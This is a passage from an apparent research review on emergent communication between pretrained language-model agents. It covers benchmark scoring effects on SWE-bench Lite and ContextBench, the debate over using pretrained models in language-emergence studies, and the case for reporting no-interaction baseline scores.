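Scores also depend on whether the receiver chooses the action that the scoring rule counts as correct. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repairs, the receiver alone scored 0% even though it named the right file about 90% of the time. It nearly always chose to read the file or run a test, but the scoring rule required an edit. Messages raised the score to 52%, possibly by conveying little more than the word "edit". On ContextBench, eight receivers given identical messages scored between 4% and 73%.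 The lowest-scoring model, MiniMax-M2.5, found the right target 61% of the time but usually chose the wrong action.

### Can pretrained agents show how language emerges?

Bailey and colleagues think that large language models can't help explain why a neural network would come to represent images or sounds in a compositional way. These models have learned from a lot of compositional text, so structure in their codes may come from that text rather than the game. On this view, researchers can isolate the causes only by using untrained agents. Cooper and Cooper exclude pretrained models for much the same reason.

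The frozen-model experiment shows why this objection is serious. In the easier game, the two optimizers independently wrote the same code into the agents' prompts, numbering the letters in order and writing each number in binary. Binary numbering appeared in the training data of all the models involved, and the researchers concede that they can't tell how much of the structure came from there.

There is also a case for pretrained agents. According to the same paper, language models already exchange messages in practical applications, and studies of networks trained from scratch can't show what models with fixed weights would do. Laboratory experiments on language evolution have long used adults who already speak a language, and researchers still learn from these experiments how memory limits and repeated transmission affect an artificial vocabulary. Untrained networks have built-in tendencies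 too, which come from their architecture and training method.

The objection is right about the origin of compositionality, but some causal questions remain open to testing. If the same models play under two conditions, their pretraining can't by itself explain a difference between the results. The frozen pair scored 45% when it was optimized without a record of earlier rounds and 89% with one, which is evidence that the record helped the models agree on a code. The original instructions scored 33% without a record, which suggests that the two models didn't start out with a shared code. A study that claims a code emerged between pretrained agents should report this no-interaction score, because two models that independently choose the same convention can succeed without learning anything from each other.
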